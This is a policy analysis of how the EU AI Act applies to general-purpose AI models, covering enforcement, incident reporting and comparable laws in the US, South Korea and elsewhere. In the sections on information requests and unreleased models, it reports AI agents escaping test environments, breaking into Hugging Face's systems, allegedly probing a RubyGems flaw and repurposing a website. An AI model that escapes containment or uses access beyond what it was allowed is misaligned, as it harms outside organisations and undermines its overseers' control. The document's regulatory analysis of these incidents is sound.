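The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission plans to add evaluation capacity, especially for cybersecurity, but aims to have it running only by 2027. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the provider or its competitors in the previous twelve months. That check could rule out some of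 the most experienced evaluators, because they often work for the developers.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one pre-training run as the same model, so a provider could try to argue that the 2027 deadline also applies to a recent version of an old model.

### The first requests for information

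On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign GPAI providers in the EU, found the title misleading given what the office wanted to know. He describes the office's approach during the first year as very cooperative. By August, the office expected providers to have checked their models' classification, written their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

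The requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these were developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, including how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing the model. It asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored use after release. It did not send these questions to every such developer, because it was already in close contact with some.

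If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, downstream providers and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be especially useful for revealing models that a company uses only internally, since customers wouldn't know about them.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one question was whether the companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of. The AI Office had reason to ask because models from both companies had gained access to other organisations'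 systems during tests that summer.

On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on such incidents, according to the European Commission. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the panel's experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. At the time of the Euronews report, the Commission had asked questions but had not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act.

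### Models that companies have not released

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incident, because most of its duties for GPAI models seem to apply only to models on the market.

The narrow reading relies on the definitions. Article 3(63) excludes models still in research or development, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the Union for the first time. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that these definitions leave an unreleased model outside the duties, however dangerous it is. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. That exception covers deliberate trials outside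 the laboratory, so it fits an unplanned escape poorly. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law had never envisaged agents escaping during testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an agent had been put into service.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during a model's testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if the model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

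The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Under the Act, a company makes a model available only if it supplies the model for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its models to Hugging Face in this sense when it lost control of them.

The rules on internal use give the Commission a better argument. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She argues that companies cannot assume a model falls outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. The exemption for internal use does not cover processes that are essential to a product or service for others, and AI companies increasingly use their models to develop new ones. If an unreleased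 model does much of the work on the next commercial model, its developer may struggle to argue that this work is not essential.

Recital 97 also supports the Commission, stating that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But recitals can't create duties, and a model that OpenAI used purely for research would probably remain outside the Act. The outcome would then depend on what else OpenAI used the model for, which the Commission could establish through a request for information.

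OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was also involved, according to Stan. Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. If Sol was already available there, the research exclusion would not protect OpenAI for that model.

Even on the broad reading, OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct before August. The duties already applied in July, but the provision on fines took effect only in August.

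### Which incidents providers have to report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. OpenAI did not report an earlier case, in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report. Independent researchers made the case public in September, alleging that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

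Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act leaves room for this because it defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. An agent that attacks a company and fails may cause none of these. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison of the EU's and California's incident rules that lists the lack of a duty to report near misses among the gaps. Regulators trying to prevent the next escape could learn as much from a failed attack as from a successful one.

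## How far has the category spread beyond the EU?

Lawmakers elsewhere began using the EU's definition of a GPAI model almost immediately, but few have enacted it. A Colorado bill copied the wording in April 2024, but legislators removed it before the governor signed the bill. Other US states have since passed laws that cover only "frontier" models, which they identify by training compute. Many governments outside the United States define something like a general-purpose model in guidance or strategy papers, but only South Korea has a binding law that classifies AI much as the EU does.

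### Colorado's copy of the definition

Colorado's SB 24-205 was mainly a law against discrimination. It required companies to use reasonable care when they developed or used AI for "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans or housing. The version introduced in April 2024, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also had a section on the "general purpose artificial intelligence model". Its definition follows Article 3(63) closely:

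| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | Colorado bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| an "AI model", including one trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision | "any form of artificial intelligence system" |
| "displays significant generality" | the same |
| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | the same |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | nothing |
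| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | the same, but "applications or systems" |
| excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before market release | excludes models used for "development, prototyping, or research" before market release |

Colorado's drafters made one important change, apart from putting two lists in alphabetical order. As the first row shows, they treated the model as a kind of system, while EU law distinguishes the two. ChatGPT, a system, would fit Colorado's definition as well as GPT-3.5, a model, does. A company that built a general chatbot on someone else's model might therefore have had to document an architecture it had never seen.

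The duties also resembled the EU's. From January 2026, a developer would have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that built on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a detailed summary of the training content. The documentation would have covered the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, as in the EU, but not the computing resources or energy consumption that the EU also requires. Colorado copied the EU's exemption for testing before release, including its exception for testing in real-world conditions.

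The copyright policy requirement made less sense in Colorado, because US law has no equivalent of the data-mining reservations that an EU policy must respect. A policy "to comply with federal and state copyright laws" would therefore have had much less to contain.

The bill differed from the EU Act in other respects. Developers would have had to tell downstream companies about key design choices and what the model was designed to optimise for, although they could have withheld trade secrets. EU providers have to document those choices and aims only for the AI Office. Open-source developers would have been exempt from all the model duties, whereas in the EU they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training content. The bill had no compute threshold and no stricter tier for the most capable models.

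The Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* would have replaced the bill's entire text but kept the definition word for word. It also proposed a test for companies that modify someone else's model. A deliberate change would count as substantial if, for example, it created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. This is much easier to meet than the European Commission's test of a third of the original training compute, and a small amount of fine-tuning could have been enough. Another part of the test referred to a "general purpose artificial intelligence system", a term the amendment did not define.

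Legislators cut that draft's definition before Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024. BSA, a trade group for software companies, had asked them to remove it. The signed act was organised by how AI is used, much like the Commission's original 2021 proposal. An amendment in August 2025 postponed the act's start date but did not restore the definition.

### US states choose "frontier" models instead

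Connecticut made a similar change more slowly. Its SB 2 used the general-purpose term in 2024 and 2025, but a Senate amendment removed it, and the House passed neither year's bill. The law Connecticut enacted in 2026 regulates "frontier developers" and uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a high-risk AI bill similar to Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.

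California had already chosen the frontier approach in SB 53, enacted in 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It uses "foundation model", the European Parliament's old term, for the broad class of models, but regulates only the few above the compute threshold.

A language model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would presumptively fall into the EU's systemic-risk tier but would not be a frontier model under SB 53. A developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would still have documentation and copyright duties in the EU, but SB 53 has no lower tier for such models.

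The two laws also use different terms for the dangers. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no direct counterpart to either term in the EU rules. A company subject to both laws therefore can't assume that an incident it must report under one must also be reported under the other.

The frontier approach appeals to state legislatures because it exempts most developers and avoids having to decide how many tasks make a model "general". But it gives up Parliament's aim for the lower tier, which was to make every developer of a general model tell downstream companies about the model they were building on.

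### A federal proposal at 10^25

The EU's number reached Congress through an AI company. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published a proposal for federal rules on advanced AI. It would cover a developer only if it met two conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

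These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, report serious incidents and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic based the scope on its understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It added that this amount may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the June ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

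David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post on X, in which he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued on 30 November that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than large laboratories, and that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

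Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, and European governments have made much the same complaint about the EU's threshold. But his argument about startups is weak against the June proposal. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, earned $80 million and spent $300 million on research would meet the compute condition but not the financial one, so it would have no obligations. His argument would be much stronger against a bill that used compute alone.

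He might have a better case about companies that fine-tune very large models. The June proposal leaves unclear whether such a company "develops" a model above the threshold. The European Commission needed a separate rule for this, and a federal law would probably need one too.

Safety advocates objected to other parts of the draft. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft has the EU's compute threshold but gives regulators much less power to act on what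 they find. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market on its own preliminary finding.

Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Hashim reports that the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, would do much the same but would require evaluators to have licences, which Anthropic's draft would not. In its June proposal, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the proposal's toughest measures. The draft does not seem to meet that condition. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

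### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence from other countries. They studied twenty jurisdictions that they call "AI middle powers", which have some influence over AI but no company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The sample includes the EU, France, Germany and seventeen jurisdictions outside the Union, from Japan and the United Kingdom to Kenya and Peru. It excludes the United States and China.

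Five researchers searched legal databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They read the original texts rather than summaries and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They found 101 laws, pending bills, strategies and guidance documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a subclass such as generative AI) or addressed risks specific to it.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition. The exceptions were Peru, Switzerland and South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. But only 42 of the 101 instruments contained a definition, and most of those were not binding. Of the twenty instruments with the force of law, just five defined the class:

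- the EU AI Act
- South Korea's framework act of 2025
- the decree that implements the Korean act
- an Australian online safety standard
- a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts.

The Australian standard applies to suppliers of internet services, and the Brazilian resolution applies to the courts. Developing a model does not by itself bring a company under either one. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would impose duties on providers, but none had become law when the study ended.

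The figure of seventeen also overstates how far the EU's concept has spread. It includes Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan, whose definitions describe generative AI by what it produces. A program that generates only company logos could fit such a definition without being general-purpose in the EU sense. According to the study's breakdown, ten of the seventeen jurisdictions outside the EU have a definition that mentions the ability to perform a variety of tasks, the core of Article 3(63).

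Even those definitions may not come from the EU. The G7's Hiroshima Process, a 2023 international agreement on AI, covered "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, before the EU Act was final. The study records which words governments use but does not trace their origin.

The comparison is also biased toward the EU, because Schwab and colleagues drew partly on the EU Act when choosing the six features they compared, such as scale, training on unlabelled data and use as a base for other systems. Only the EU's definition has all six, and they acknowledge that this reflects their framework as much as EU law. They also chose the sample deliberately, so its proportions don't represent the world as a whole. The count of binding laws is less affected by the bias toward the EU, since a law either defines the class or doesn't, although the researchers still had to decide what qualified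 as a definition.

### South Korea's version

Most governments in the study decide whether a model is covered by comparing it with a written description or looking at the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger, such as training compute, and let the authorities designate a model. South Korea also considers how an AI system is used.

The Korean law took effect in January 2026, and its implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. The law requires "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that deploy AI, to assess and manage risks. It is the only law in the study outside the EU that places binding risk-assessment duties on model developers across the whole economy.

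Korea's rules resemble the EU's systemic-risk tier more than the broader general-purpose AI (GPAI) category beneath it. Korean definitions refer to scale, unlabelled training data, advanced capability and impact, but not to performing a variety of tasks or serving as a base for other systems. They also describe systems rather than models. The translated wording may be inexact because the research team had no proficient Korean reader and relied on AI-assisted translation, with experts resolving discrepancies.

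### Does compliance stay in Europe?

The EU's rules could also spread without any other government copying them. Companies sometimes change a product to satisfy EU law and then sell the same version everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. The usual example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Many companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with it and then had little reason to keep weaker privacy protections elsewhere.

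Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether this will happen with AI. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by region. A provider can use the same trained model in every market and change only the paperwork, giving full documentation to European customers and the legal minimum to everyone else. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the model itself.

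Iradukunda (2025) starts from that exception and argues that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will end up following it worldwide. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to each product built on it, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

The two arguments apply to different duties. A provider can easily restrict its documentation for downstream companies to Europe, but not its public summary of training content, which a novelist in Ohio can also read. If it removes works from the training data because European rightsholders have reserved their rights, users everywhere get the resulting model. Safety tests also matter outside Europe, because a dangerous ability found before a European release is present in the same model in Texas. Some safeguards are easier to confine to Europe. Filters that block certain answers and identity checks on users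 are separate from the model, so a company could turn them on in one country and off in another.

Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which gives some support to the idea of a common baseline. It suggests that the company finds one process easier than several. But it doesn't show that the EU sets the standard, because where laws overlap, a company can build its process around whichever is strictest on each point, and sometimes that will be California's.

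Any such effect also depends on whether companies expect the EU to enforce its rules. The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that the EU can enforce them, because implementation of the Act has been repeatedly delayed and acting against American developers is politically difficult. He concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI. His point about delays applies mainly to the rules for high-risk systems. The GPAI duties began on schedule, and the AI Office has started to use its powers.
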